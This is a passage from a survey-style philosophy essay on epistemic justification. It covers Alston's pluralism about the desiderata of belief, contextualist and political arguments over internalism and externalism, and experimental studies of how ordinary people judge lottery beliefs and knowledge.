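- Garage: He believes it for the same reason, but her car is being repaired this week and nobody has told him. Without it, she is at home most of the time.
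- Spring day: She told him this morning that she would be out, but he has forgotten. He believes that she is out because it is a beautiful spring day.

| Desideratum | Driveway | Garage | Spring day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has grounds that make the belief likely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bases it on such grounds | Yes | No | No |
| Formed it reliably | Yes | No | No |
| Bases it on grounds he would approve on reflection | Yes | Yes | No |
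| Can easily tell what grounds he has | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knows that his grounds are adequate | Yes | No | No |

Many internalists would say the man's belief is justified in Garage, and a simple reliabilist might say it isn't. In Spring day, Feldman and Conee could say that the belief is justified for him but not well-founded. All of them could accept every entry in the table, and Alston thought they would then have little left to argue about.

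They could still argue about some of the entries. In Garage, the man's way of forming the belief is unreliable if we count only this week, but reliable if we count the whole marriage. This is the old problem of how to classify belief-forming processes. Alston set it aside in 1993, but epistemologists who stop talking about justification will still have to solve it.

The table also helps clarify what Alston could say about Vicki, whose beliefs resemble the one in Garage. He thought that a belief based on grounds is reliably formed just when those grounds make it objectively likely. If "adequate" grounds are ones that make a belief objectively likely, then Vicki has neither adequate grounds nor reliability, and Alston can't mean, as he might seem to, that she lacks only reliability. The good feature of her beliefs must be the one Foley described, that she would approve of her grounds on reflection.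 Alston's diagnosis of the dispute survives, but what internalists value about Vicki's beliefs is something he considered second best.

Under Alston's proposal, epistemologists would explain what each desideratum is, work out whether people can achieve it, and ask when it matters most. For example, it would be good to be able to find, just by thinking, all of one's beliefs that support a claim, but Alston doubted that anyone can survey all their beliefs this way.

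Alston expected the change to make internalism harder to defend. Internalists can now say that it is part of the concept of justification that only what a person can discover by reflection counts. Without that concept, they need a reason for someone who is evaluating her beliefs to ignore the other things she knows. The traditional reason is that any argument for the reliability of perception is circular, because it has to rely on perception at some point. He replied that reflection has the same problem, because people have to use reflection to defend it. Internalists would have to give a better reason, though they may have one.

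Clarke-Doane points out in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology* that a profile doesn't settle whether to keep a belief. Someone who learns that her belief has one kind of support and lacks another still has to make that decision. By contrast, when physicists discovered that whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer's frame of reference, they could just say which frame they meant, and no question was left over. Clarke-Doane doesn't think a single concept of justification would settle the decision either. Even if everyone used "justified" in the same way, somebody could invent a rival concept and ask which of the two to follow.

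The conflict often disappears for the believer herself, though, once she knows about it. If the man in Garage finds out where the car is, he will no longer approve of his grounds and will have no reason to think his wife is out. The conflict also disappears for Norman once he has checked his visions. Internalist and externalist desiderata conflict most sharply when the person assessing a belief knows something that the believer doesn't.

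### Truth as the only goal

*Review of William P Alston's Beyond justification* (Chrisman, 2007) describes how Alston ranked the desiderata in his book. Truth comes first, followed by features that make a belief likely to be true, such as adequate grounds and reliability. Next are features that help people tell true beliefs from false ones, such as knowing that their grounds are adequate, and then features of whole systems of belief, such as coherence and explanatory power. Alston rejected a last group, which concerns permission and duty.

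The ranking depends on Alston's view that cognition has one basic goal, having true beliefs about things that interest us or matter to us. Chrisman imagines an opponent who cares more about understanding the world than about collecting unconnected truths, and who therefore ranks explanatory power above reliability. Another might give priority to being able to defend a belief against challenges, because she thinks that inquiry ends only with knowledge and that knowledge requires this ability. Alston would reply that aiming at truth is what makes an evaluation epistemic. But these opponents agree that truth, knowledge and understanding are all good, and disagree only about which is central. This is the sort of dispute that led Alston to give up on justification, so Chrisman thinks Alston should have been a pluralist about the goals of cognition too.

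In *Alston, Aristotle, and Epistemic Normativity*, McCraw (2022) thinks that Alston's focus on truth unifies epistemology too much. If nothing connected the desiderata, it would be hard to say what makes them all epistemic. But if truth connects them, McCraw argues, epistemology again has a single criterion, much like the one Alston rejected. McCraw prefers a looser kind of unity that Aristotle found in talk about being. Aristotle compared it to the word "healthy", which applies to a diet, a complexion and a person in different ways, all related to a person's health. McCraw would put the intellectually virtuous person at the centre of epistemology and relate the desiderata to her in different ways.

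This complaint is no reason to return to a single property of justification. Sleep and exercise both serve health, and nobody needs to work out which of them is the real "healthiness". The complaint is more of a problem for Alston's ranking, because if a feature matters only as far as it helps people believe truths, we could in principle replace the whole profile with one score.

Alston's reasons for rejecting duties are also open to question. One was that it makes no sense to permit or forbid beliefs, because people can't believe things at will. Chrisman replies that people apply "ought" to many things nobody chooses directly. For example, Wilfrid Sellars thought that one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved.

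Alston argued separately that forming a belief without neglecting any intellectual duty isn't connected to truth in the right way, because even a person who keeps an open mind and checks all her calculations may end up with a belief that isn't likely to be true. Chrisman answers that careful people are still more likely to be right than careless ones. His answer seems stronger than Alston's argument, since Alston kept being able to identify one's grounds on his list, and that doesn't guarantee that a belief is likely to be true either.

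### What persistent disagreement shows

Alston argued that epistemologists have different concepts of justification. He thought this best explained why they cannot find a neutral description of what they are debating or agree on how to extend their examples. He saw that decades of disagreement among clever people are not enough to show that they are talking about different things. People also argue endlessly about whether particular differences between individuals are genetic, and they are clearly disagreeing about the same thing.

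But, as Cohen's comparison with causation suggests, a shared concept that is hard to apply could have the same effects. Alston mentions people who find it self-evident that an effect can't come before its cause, and others who find it self-evident that it can. He uses them to show that reflection is fallible, which makes sense only if they are disagreeing about the same thing. He adds that some epistemologists are convinced on reflection that the demon's victims have justified beliefs, while others are convinced that they don't. But if these epistemologists have different concepts, as he argued earlier in the paper, both groups may be right, and the example doesn't show that reflection is fallible.

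In a 2016 reply to the book, Sanford Goldberg argues that Alston's arguments, alone or combined, give no reason to abandon the idea of a single property of justification. He also suggests that Alston, who tried to stay neutral between theories of justification, may have taken a side on one of the main issues. Alston's ranking does look partisan, since it puts reliability above access to one's grounds, as many externalists would.

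Smithies (2015), in *Why Justification Matters*, agrees with Alston that beliefs can be good in several ways, but wants to keep the word "justification". He tries to avoid a merely verbal dispute by first saying what the concept is for. He takes his answer from Alston's earlier work, which connected the concept to the practice of critically reflecting on one's beliefs. On Smithies's account, someone has a justified belief if she holds it on a basis on which it would survive ideal reflection on her present evidence. Children and animals can have justified beliefs even if they can't reflect, because the belief only has to be one that would survive reflection by an idealised version of them.

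This makes clear what Smithies is talking about, but doesn't show that other epistemologists have been talking about the same thing. Someone who thinks the concept is for picking out informants could use his method to define justification in terms of reliability. Alston could therefore accept everything Smithies says about reflection and treat the result as a theory of one desideratum.

A more limited claim than Alston's would explain many of the disputes. Anne Meylan (2017), in *The Pluralism of Justification*, argues that reliabilists, philosophers who require access to one's grounds, and probably many others use "justified" for different technical properties. Her claim is about how philosophers use the word, so there could still be one ordinary concept of justification that they have all moved away from. Wayne Riggs (1995), in *Epistemic Pluralism*, went further and denied that there is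 a single notion even before philosophers start theorising. He thought that it may be an accident that what someone believes is true, or an accident that she believes this truth. Either kind of accident counts against justification, so two people could agree that justification excludes accidents while thinking of different ones.

In a master's thesis, *Why Pluralism About Epistemic Justification is the Worst of Both Worlds*, Hirshland (2022) argues that pluralists do even worse than their rivals at accounting for judgements about cases. The cases of Vicki and Norman show how this might happen. Many people think that Vicki's beliefs are justified and that Norman's is not. If "justified" has both an internalist and an externalist sense, Vicki and Norman each have justified beliefs in one sense but not in the other. A pluralist therefore has to explain why so many people use the internalist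 sense for both of them, and why some people insist that Vicki's beliefs are just not justified, without adding "in one sense".

Hirshland also argues that pluralists have trouble specifying a single concept for any given purpose. This could be a problem for Eder, and the earlier difficulties in saying which norms can guide people lend the objection some support. Neither objection weakens Alston's position much. He didn't assign a concept of justification to each purpose, and he didn't need to show that people's verdicts about who is "justified" are correct, because he wanted to stop giving such verdicts.

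We can test whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "justified", internalists and externalists would agree that Vicki has the same experiences as Norma but unreliable perception. They might still disagree about whether Vicki ought to believe what she does, though that dispute might also be verbal if "ought" is as unclear as "justified". They might also disagree about which features inquirers should care about most. This disagreement seems real, but it is about what is valuable, and settling it doesn't require finding the correct analysis of justification.

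### Bradley's contextualism

Bradley (2025), in *Context-sensitive Epistemic Justification*, explains the dispute without replacing or abandoning the concept. He thinks "justified" is a little like "tall". Michael Jordan, at 1.98 metres, is tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player, so one speaker can truly call him tall and another can truly deny it if they have different comparison groups in mind. The word has a constant meaning, but what it takes to count as tall depends on the conversation. Philosophers call this kind of view contextualism.

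Many linguists treat "ought" similarly. Whether Bob ought to take an umbrella depends on what the speakers take as given, such as the fact that it is raining, and on a goal, such as staying dry. Bradley assumes that a person is justified in believing something if and only if she ought to believe it, though he says "is permitted to" would work as well. He keeps the goal fixed and lets the facts taken as given vary with the speakers' purposes in talking. Speakers choosing an informant can include facts about reliability. Speakers deciding what to believe, or whether to praise or blame someone, naturally include only facts within the believer's perspective.

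In one of his examples, an anthropologist says that the people of a certain culture have superstitious and therefore unjustified beliefs. A colleague replies that the beliefs are justified, because following the elders of one's community is a good way to form beliefs. The first anthropologist can accept this new standard and agree. Or she can explain that by "unjustified" she meant that nobody should rely on these people for information about the subject.

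If Bradley is right, internalists and externalists have both noticed something true about some conversations and wrongly extended it to all of them. Alston thought that beliefs can have several good features that can't be reduced to one another, whereas Bradley derives the different standards from one rule. Bradley also doesn't give truth the central role that Alston gave it.

Richard Pettigrew, who also builds on Alston's work, thinks instead that "justification" has several related meanings, as "book" can mean a text or a printed copy. Bradley replies that if the word seemed to have different meanings in this way, nobody would have thought internalists and externalists were disagreeing. He also finds at least six views in the literature about what can justify a belief. The candidates range from mental states that the believer can access to her knowledge of the very thing she believes. He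 thinks these views form a spectrum, more like the many standards for "tall" than the few meanings of "book".

But a similar point counts against Bradley. An argument about whether Michael Jordan is tall would end quickly, because someone would ask whether "tall" meant tall for a basketball player. Yet epistemologists kept arguing about justification after Lehrer and Cohen distinguished personal from verific justification in 1983. Either context-sensitivity is much harder to notice in "justified" than in "tall", or some epistemologists disagree about something else, such as which standard has real authority. Bradley allows for that position but finds the idea of such authority obscure.

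Bradley's account also needs a change to the usual theory of "ought". On that theory, speakers take as given a set of possible worlds, each complete in every detail. A complete description of Norman's world includes both the reliability of his clairvoyance and his lack of evidence, so it doesn't determine which of these matters to whether his belief is justified. Bradley therefore lets speakers pick out some facts and ignore others. He calls this a small departure, but his explanation of the dispute relies mostly on it, and the success of the usual theory is not evidence for the change.

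The account may also be too flexible. Some philosophers think only true beliefs can be justified, and Bradley accommodates them by letting speakers take the truth of the belief itself as given. He thinks this is plausible when speakers are evaluating a source of information. But in such a conversation even a lucky guess would count as justified, and people looking for a good informant don't usually call lucky guesses justified.

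Bradley finds some support in a 2013 study by Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar. More empathetic participants were more willing to say that characters in sceptical scenarios had justified beliefs. Bradley would expect this, because empathetic people more readily take the perspective of someone who has been deceived. But they may also just be more generous when they judge others.

Even if contextualism is true, epistemologists would need to say which standard they have in mind when they call a belief justified. In practice, "justified given his evidence" and "justified given how reliable he is" give a listener much the same information as two lines of Alston's profile. Bradley (2025), in *Ought, context, and why epistemologists are talking past each other*, adds that philosophers can still argue about which contexts matter most. He also considers whether "justification" is a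 technical term invented by philosophers. In that case, he says, they could argue about which concept is best to invent, and a contextualist could recommend the context-sensitive one. The contextualist would then be defending a proposal for a new concept, as Carnap's followers do.

### Sorting and building

Alston doubts that philosophers should keep looking for the correct analysis of "justified", and so do Carnap's followers, such as Olsson and Eder. Olsson and Eder want to replace the inexact concept with a more exact one, or with several, so we would still be able to judge whether a belief is justified in a new sense. Alston instead separates features that epistemologists already value and asks how each is related to the truth. Because he doesn't replace the old concept, he doesn't need to decide how closely a new one should resemble it.

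The difference is smaller when Alston explains the individual desiderata, because "adequate grounds" and "reliable" are inexact too. In his book he held that an experience is an adequate ground for a perceptual belief if experiences of that kind would generally produce true beliefs across a large and varied range of cases. Ordinary speakers have probably never considered how large or varied that range must be. Making such a concept more exact for epistemology is very close to what Carnap meant by explication, though Alston would have to do it once for each inexact desideratum.

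Some inquirers also have to make a yes-or-no decision. A journal editor must either publish a finding or reject it, and a jury has to reach a verdict. An explicationist can give them a concept with a threshold, like the 0.9 in concept G. Alston could reply that the editor needs only to choose the desideratum that matters for her decision, such as how likely the evidence makes the finding, and decide how much of it to require. She would then have an exact standard for a stated purpose, whether or not she called it "justification".

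## Choosing a concept of justification for moral and political use

A jury sometimes has to judge a defendant's beliefs as well as form its own. If he hurt someone because of a mistake, it matters whether he had good reason for his mistaken belief. Some philosophers choose between concepts of justification by asking which one would serve moral or political purposes like judging a defendant.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, distinguishes arguments from practical, moral or political use from two more familiar kinds. When philosophers argue from cases, such as that of Norman the clairvoyant, they try to describe the concept people already have. When they argue from theoretical role, they ask what justification has to be like to play its role in epistemology, and may change the existing concept to fit. When they argue from practical,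 moral or political use, they are much less concerned with the existing concept, because they are looking for whichever one would serve people's ends best.

Pettigrew points out that these arguments could support three different accounts without contradicting each other. The concept people have, the best concept for epistemology and the best concept for politics might all be different. For example, ordinary speakers may be internalists even if a reliabilist concept would help to fight injustice.

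A concept can be politically useful because it groups things that people have reason to treat alike. One of Pettigrew's examples is Kristie Dotson's concept of epistemic oppression. Without it, people might notice that a debate shuts out certain groups, and separately that a school does, but not look for a common remedy. Other concepts help with prediction. The "Overton window" is the range of policies that the public will tolerate. Someone who has this concept and hears minor politicians in the ruling party make extreme proposals may expect the party to announce a milder version soon.

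### Blame and the bottle of gin

Jeremy picks up what looks exactly like his bottle of gin, from the spot where he left it an hour ago, and pours Isaak a glass. But Felix has put the gin away and left paint stripper there in an identical bottle, and Isaak becomes severely ill. Whether Jeremy is to blame seems to depend on whether he was justified in believing that the bottle contained gin. Pettigrew uses this example to explain a well-known argument for internalism:

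1. Whether someone is to blame for acting on a belief depends on whether the belief was justified.
2. People are not to blame for bad luck that they could not have detected.
3. So whether a belief is justified cannot depend on facts that the believer could not have detected, such as what was really in the bottle.

The first premise is doubtful, because people can escape blame without being justified. Pettigrew himself mentions someone who has to decide quickly and makes a small mistake in a calculation. She has an excuse for her false belief, but most internalists would not call that belief justified. Anyone who assigns blame needs a concept of excusable belief, but the argument does not show that this is the concept of justification.

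### Littlejohn's loan sharks

Littlejohn argues in *Justification and the Truth-Connection* that only true beliefs are justified. He thinks people call beliefs justified to pick out the ones fit to use in deciding what to do. Jeremy's belief was reasonable but not fit to use in deciding what to pour.

In Littlejohn's loan shark case, Harry sees a man who looks exactly like Bobby, an enemy who wants to harm him, and takes aim with a revolver. In one version the man is Bobby, and in the other he is Bobby's identical twin, who intends no harm. Harry has the same evidence in both. But Littlejohn thinks that if Audrey forcibly stops him from shooting, Harry has a complaint against her only when the man is Bobby, because only then is he defending himself against a real threat. A concept of justification that helps to explain who may interfere would therefore have to count Harry's belief that the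 man is Bobby as justified only when it is true. Reliabilism would count it as justified in both versions, since recognising people by their faces is a reliable process even if it sometimes fails with twins.

Littlejohn puts Harry's false belief in a separate category of excusable belief. An excuse shows that someone behaved reasonably, while a justification shows that they were right. He allows that Harry himself is "justified", in that nobody can fault how he formed his belief, but denies that the belief is. People may be glad of an excuse after they discover a mistake, but he thinks they want a justification while they are still deciding what to believe.

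More recently, Littlejohn, in *Is justification just in the head?*, tells a similar story about Agnes, who owes money to a loan shark called Spike. He has threatened to kill her, and when he and his men corner her in a bar and ignore her warning, she shoots him. In another version, the men are actors in a play about gangsters, who reasonably take her for another member of the cast with a prop gun. Whatever Agnes believed, the actor had a right not to be shot, so Littlejohn thinks that if onlookers intervened, it should have been to stop her. He also describes someone who breaks a window to get into her own house and then finds that the house belongs to someone else. She may not be to blame, but she has to pay for the window. Littlejohn takes both cases to show that an action can be excusable without being justified, and he extends this to belief:

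1. What justifies a belief also justifies doing what the person knows she may do if the belief is true.
2. Whether an action is justified can depend on facts outside the person's mind, such as who has a right not to be shot.
3. So whether a belief is justified can depend on such facts too.

Internalists can reject the first premise and say that Agnes was justified in believing that she was in danger but not in shooting. Littlejohn finds this bizarre, because internalists would be telling her to keep believing that she should shoot while denying that she should. But he also thinks that "should" has two senses, one that depends on the facts and one that depends on the person's information. Given her information, Agnes should believe that she is in danger and should shoot, but given the facts, she should do neither. If both senses are legitimate, the argument supports having an externalist concept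 but not abandoning the internalist one.

The argument also doesn't show that every justified belief is true. Many false beliefs never lead anyone to violate a right. If Harry mistakenly believes that a stranger is called Bobby and greets him by that name, he wrongs nobody. To show that this belief is unjustified too, Littlejohn needs his further claim that the norms of belief require people to believe only what is true.

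### Srinivasan's three cases

In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan (2020) uses three political cases to argue for externalism. In one, Nour reliably senses that her dinner host is racist but cannot say how she knows.

In another case, Charles, who is from a working-class family, joins an Oxford college. One fellow is surprised that he is so well-spoken, and others call him "Chavvy Charles" behind his back. When he complains, the Master, who is also from a working-class family, tells him that it was playful and that he is being oversensitive. Charles is good at detecting class prejudice and dismisses what the Master says. But he has never heard of false consciousness, the idea that oppressed people can absorb their oppressors' outlook, so he cannot explain why the Master is wrong.

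The third case is about Radha, who lives in rural India with a husband who beats her. Everyone she knows says that disobedient wives deserve this, and after careful thought she agrees.

Srinivasan judges Nour's and Charles's beliefs justified, and Radha's unjustified but excusable. She compares each case with one that philosophers have used against externalism. Nour resembles Norman, the clairvoyant. Charles resembles a gallery visitor who can see that a sculpture is red and ignores an assistant's false claim that a hidden red light is making it look that way. Radha resembles Vicki, the deceived believer in the vat, because she does her best in a world that systematically misleads her. Yet people tend to side with internalists about the older cases and, Srinivasan thinks, with externalists about hers. She argues that if either set of verdicts is unreliable, it is more likely the one about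 vats and clairvoyants, because sexism, racism and class prejudice are part of ordinary life.

This argument depends on whether the paired cases are alike. Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, shares all of Srinivasan's verdicts but thinks that each pair differs in a way that matters. He imagines that Nour has learned the signs of Asperger's from her brother and senses that her host has it, but can't say what the signs were. This belief also seems justified, although no oppression is involved. Schwarz suspects that the relevant difference is the strangeness of clairvoyance. Most people have good reason to distrust a sudden hunch about the President's location, but not a hunch about someone they have just had dinner with.

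Schwarz compares Charles with the gallery visitor by asking how likely each would be to hear the same testimony if their belief were true. Suppose both are initially 99.9 per cent confident. Gallery assistants rarely invent hidden lights, so let the assistant mention a light in only 1 in 10,000 cases where the sculpture really is red, but in half the cases where a light is misleading the visitor. By Bayes' theorem, the testimony should lower her confidence to about 17 per cent. But a Master might well deny that his college is prejudiced even if it is. If he would deny it 90 per cent of the time when the college is prejudiced and every time when it isn't, Charles should still be about 99.9 per cent confident. The numbers for the testimony are only illustrative, but they show how an internalist could approve of Charles and criticise the visitor.

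Schwarz's reply about Radha is less convincing. He points out that Vicki seems to see her hands, whereas Radha has only heard people defend a view, and hearing a view defended is not always evidence for it. But Radha has heard it from everyone she trusts, and her own reflection supports it. Many people hold their moral beliefs on a similar basis.

### Whether externalism is politically useful

Srinivasan attributes the difference between the two sets of verdicts to "bad ideology", her term for widespread false beliefs that sustain oppression and are sustained by it. Where there is bad ideology, she suggests, people care less about whether a belief was reasonable from the believer's point of view and more about how the believer relates to a system that hides the truth.

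She says that this explanation is merely psychological and doesn't show that externalism is correct. But she says it could favour externalism under Sally Haslanger's "ameliorative" approach, in which we look for the concept that would be most useful morally or politically. This argument doesn't depend on the verdicts about cases. Someone who thinks that Radha's belief is justified in the ordinary sense could still adopt a concept on which it isn't, if that concept did more good.

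Srinivasan thinks the benefit of externalism is that it allows structural explanations, which explain something by the larger system it belongs to. For example, we can explain why a housewife does most of the housework by her own preferences or, structurally, by what society expects of women. Externalists can likewise say that Radha's belief is unjustified because an ideology has cut her off from the truth, and that Nour's is justified because her social position helps her see through ideology. Srinivasan argues that internalists can appeal only to what is in each woman's mind.

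Pettigrew replies that both sides begin with the individual. A reliabilist says that Nour's belief is justified because she has a reliable way of detecting racism. We reach the structural explanation when we ask why she has it. One answer, which Pettigrew draws from Charles Mills, is that people living under racism often have to study the dominant group to survive.

Internalists can add a second stage too. If Charles later learns about false consciousness and can explain why the Master is mistaken, his belief becomes justified by internalist standards. He can give this explanation because of facts about his society: other people have developed the idea, the society is open enough for him to find their work, and he has time to read it.

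This reply works less well for Radha. An internalist who thinks her belief is justified can't give a structural explanation of why it is unjustified. But he can still explain why it is false and why her evidence misleads her, and this explanation would mention the same ideology. It is not clear what someone who wants to change Radha's society would gain by adding that her belief is unjustified.

In *Radical Internalism*, Johnson King (2020) shares Srinivasan's politics but thinks internalism serves them better. In one of her cases, Alice, a white woman, senses that her Black colleague Liam is dismissive and slightly aggressive towards her because she is a woman. He replies that people often see Black men as aggressive whatever they do, and reminds her of times he was especially gracious. Alice ignores him because she is sure that things are as they seem to her. Johnson King thinks Alice's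 belief is not well justified, even if it is true and comes from a reliable sensitivity to sexism.

On Johnson King's view, people earn justification by checking whether their evidence is incomplete or distorted. They should find out where they have social advantages and be humbler on related topics, but trust themselves more where they are at a disadvantage. Alice could follow this advice, whereas she can't tell just by reflecting whether her sense of Liam is reliable. On this view, Radha's belief is fairly well justified if she has thought hard about it. Johnson King prefers this verdict because it gives Radha credit for her reasoning and does not treat her as a "helpless dupe". But her view also implies that Nour's belief is less justified if racism has made Nour doubt her own judgement and so never examine it. Johnson King admits that this is uncomfortable.

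Johnson King and Srinivasan have the same political aims but choose opposite concepts, partly because Srinivasan wants to describe what oppression does to people's access to the truth, while Johnson King wants to tell people what to do about it. "Politically useful" is therefore too vague to settle which concept to adopt.

### Epistemic weapons

Pettigrew also argues that internalist justification has a political use of its own. He says that one person epistemically harms another by leaving them with less of what is valuable in inquiry, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding, than they would otherwise have had. An epistemic weapon is a means by which a person, a group or a whole society can do this, such as lying. A politician can also use one without lying, by announcing that the economy has grown but not that the poorest people are worse off.

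Pettigrew's main example is an unscrupulous prosecutor. Police in a town of 100,000 people compare everyone's DNA with a sample from a murder scene and arrest the first person who matches. The test is wrong for 1 per cent of innocent people and 1 per cent of guilty people. If exactly one resident is guilty, about 1,000 innocent people will match, so without other evidence the defendant has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being guilty. The prosecutor tells the jury about the match and the error rates. He expects them to ignore how many innocent people the police tested and conclude that the defendant is 99 per cent likely to be guilty.

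Charles faces a different weapon, gaslighting, even if the Master doesn't intend it. The Master seems well placed to judge, so Charles might sensibly conclude that he had misread the other fellows and give up a true belief. Pettigrew thinks that gaslighting works on people who respond well to their evidence, unlike the prosecutor's weapon, which works on people who respond badly to it. To defend themselves, jurors need to learn to reason better about probabilities, but that might not protect Charles, who needs better evidence about the Master.

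Pettigrew's claim that gaslighting always relies on an internally justified response is probably too strong. Someone can wear down another person's confidence by repetition or ridicule without giving her any good reason to doubt herself. The distinction between the two weapons is still useful, but may be difficult to draw in terms of reliability. A reliabilist could say that trusting well-placed people is usually a reliable process and that ignoring base rates isn't. But nearly everyone Radha trusts is wrong about how husbands may treat their wives, so trusting them on this subject is unreliable. A reliabilist who judged processes by how well they work in her community would class her with the jurors, even though teaching her statistics would not help.

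It does not follow that people need the word "justified" to describe these weapons. They could ask whether the target responded well to her evidence. Responding well to evidence is one of the good features of belief that Alston wanted to study separately. Pettigrew accepts that philosophers could use all the same concepts while denying that any of them is justification.

### Several concepts and one word

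Following Alston, Pettigrew prefers to say that there are several concepts of justification. Like Carnap, he uses the comparison with "probability", a word that covers more than one concept. Philosophers now distinguish credence, a person's degree of confidence, from chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows, and they don't argue about which is the real probability.

Pettigrew thinks epistemologists may resist doing the same with justification because the word matters too much in morality and law. Suppose people accept that nobody may stop someone who is justified in believing that he is under attack. If internalists decide what "justified" means, this rule protects Harry while he aims at the innocent twin. Pettigrew proposes rewriting such rules so that each names the precise concept it needs. He adds that pluralism could still be true even if this proved impossible in practice.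 But if someone recommends a concept for its practical effects, it matters a great deal whether judges and other people would use it as intended.

Srinivasan doubts that pluralism about justification is enough to end the dispute. Many externalists want to keep some internalist notion, such as reasonableness, but insist that knowledge requires the externalist kind of justification. A pluralist would therefore have to accept several kinds of knowledge as well.

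Pettigrew and Johnson King allow that someone can be justified in believing a repugnant moral theory. Littlejohn replies briefly that it is unclear whether they also think such a person would be justified in acting on it. A pluralist can answer that an internalist justification for a belief supports only an internalist justification for acting on it, and that the action can still violate someone's rights. Littlejohn could accept much of this, since he now thinks responses can be justified in a subjective or an objective sense.

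### Whether these are purposes of inquiry

The purpose of assigning blame and deciding who may use force is to treat people properly, not to find things out. A court has to inquire into what Jeremy believed and why, but whether to blame him is a moral question. Epistemic weapons have more to do with inquiry, because they do harm by causing a loss of things like truth and knowledge. Even scientists with no interest in politics would want to know whether a colleague's mistake came from bad data or bad reasoning. Srinivasan's concept could also help inquirers, since someone who wants to know whether the host is racist would do well to ask Nour.

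Choosing a concept for political reasons is also different from calling a belief justified because it is politically welcome. Srinivasan thinks that abortion is permissible, but she imagines a case in which it is wrong and Thomas can sense this, although everyone in his left-wing community tells him otherwise. She judges that his belief would be justified. She may want an externalist concept partly for political reasons, but she applies it by considering how the belief is connected to the truth.

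Still, a concept that is useful for justice may work badly in inquiry. Suppose researchers believe 100 equally well-supported hypotheses, of which 95 are true, and can't tell which five are false. On Littlejohn's view, at most 95 of their beliefs are justified, but the researchers can't use this fact to decide which ones to rely on. They need a concept based on how well the evidence supports each hypothesis. His concept is more useful afterwards, when people know the facts and want to decide who owes compensation to whom.

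The conflict would be worse if people dropped the connection between justification and truth. None of these philosophers suggests doing so, but a community might decide to call every sincere report of discrimination justified, because victims suffer so much when nobody believes them. If Alice sincerely says that Liam is sexist, and Liam sincerely says that Alice is only reacting to a racial stereotype, both reports would count as justified. Someone trying to find out what happened would need another concept to decide whom to believe.

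If an investigator has her own concept of justification, she can use it to investigate, and the community can keep its concept for deciding how to treat people who report discrimination. The two purposes conflict only if a single concept has to serve both, or if people forget which concept they are using. In that case the community would have to decide whether fairer treatment could make up for more mistakes about what happened.

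## Whether ordinary people have a concept of epistemic justification

Replacing a concept has a drawback only if people were using it. Goldman meant to capture ordinary standards for justified belief, and Olsson thinks there may be two ordinary concepts of justified belief. Eder, however, suspects that only philosophers have such a concept. If she is right, there is no ordinary concept to analyse or preserve, and internalists and externalists are choosing between technical concepts.

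Some researchers have tried to find out how other people use "justified" by telling them short stories and asking about the characters' beliefs.

### Lottery tickets

Many of the stories are about lotteries. Most epistemologists think that nobody can know from the long odds alone that a ticket has lost. Some also think that the odds justify believing only that it has very probably lost, not that it has lost.

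In *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, Turri and Friedman (2014) told 45 people in the United States about Lois, who turns down a lottery ticket because she doesn't want to buy a losing ticket. The ticket is a loser. Participants chose whether Lois "knows" or "only believes" that it is a loser, and whether she is "justified" or "unjustified" in believing it. In another experiment, with 133 people, some read that Ellen, a statistician, correctly calculates that her ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, and others read that she sees a winning number different from hers announced on the news.

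Friedman and Turri (2015), in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, gave each of 138 people one of three stories. In the lottery story, Abigail sees a man with a ticket and correctly tells her son that it is a losing one. In the other two, she correctly says that an animal is a zebra, although her son suggests it might be a painted mule. About three quarters of those who read a zebra story said Abigail knew the animal was a zebra, but only 11 per cent of those who read the lottery story said she knew the ticket was a losing one.

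Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, made the odds explicit when they asked 269 people whether a character called Harry is justified in believing that his lottery ticket has lost. In the first story, Harry missed the news but remembers that the ticket has a one in 14 million chance of winning. In the second, he has watched the news and none of his numbers match. In the third, he has watched the news, but the next programme mentions a presenter who once read out the wrong results, and a statistician puts the chance of such a mistake at one in a million. In one version of the survey, Harry believes only that the ticket has very likely lost, while Jennifer, who co-owns it, believes that it has lost.

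The table gives the percentages who said that each character knows, or is justified in believing, that the ticket has lost.

| Character | Basis for the belief | "Knows" | "Justified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lois | Presumably the odds | 9% | 80% |
| Abigail | Presumably the odds | 11% | 83% |
| Ellen | The odds | 27% | 98% |
| Ellen | The news | 89% | 98% |
| Harry or Jennifer | The odds | – | 83% |
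| Harry or Jennifer | The news | – | 96% |
| Harry or Jennifer | The news, with a known chance of error | – | 89% |

Most people therefore call a belief based on the odds justified, even though they deny that it is knowledge. Jonathan Sutton, who thinks that only knowledge is justified belief, had suggested that people may confuse the belief that a ticket has lost with the belief that it has probably lost, and so call the first belief justified. Ebert and colleagues' version with Harry and Jennifer tests this, because participants see both beliefs side by side. They noticed the difference, since 94 per cent said that Harry's more cautious belief was justified, whatever his evidence. But seeing the contrast had no significant effect on how many said that Jennifer's belief was justified. This counts against Sutton's explanation, although only 87 people saw this version, so the survey could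 have missed a small effect.

### Andy and his daughter

Other researchers have asked whether people think knowledge requires justification. *Experimental Evidence that Knowledge Entails Justification* (Nolte, Rose and Turri, 2021) responds to an experiment about Sunil, who suffers from delusions. "Demons" tell him that Hillary Clinton is the US secretary of state, which was true at the time. On average, participants leaned towards saying he knew it. But the experimenters had not asked whether his belief was justified, so participants might have thought it was.

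Nolte and colleagues therefore asked about both. In their first experiment, each of 261 American adults read one of five stories and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In one story, Andy's daughter has no alibi for a serious crime, and the police have strong evidence against her. Andy considers all of this and still feels that she must be innocent, and she is. The average rating was 4.08 for the statement that Andy knows she is innocent and 4.77 for the statement that he is justified in believing it. The statement about justification had a higher average rating than the one about knowledge in all five stories.

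The researchers suspected that some participants had moral or practical justification in mind. In a second experiment, with another 261 people, they changed the statement that Andy is justified to say that the evidence justifies him in believing that his daughter is innocent. The average fell from 4.77 to 2.77, while the average for "knows" was 4.60. In a story about cheating, the new wording lowered the average from 4.34 to 2.88. In the other three stories, it changed the average by about 0.2 or less. Of the 81 people who said that the character in the accusation or cheating story had knowledge, 63 per cent denied that the evidence justified the belief.

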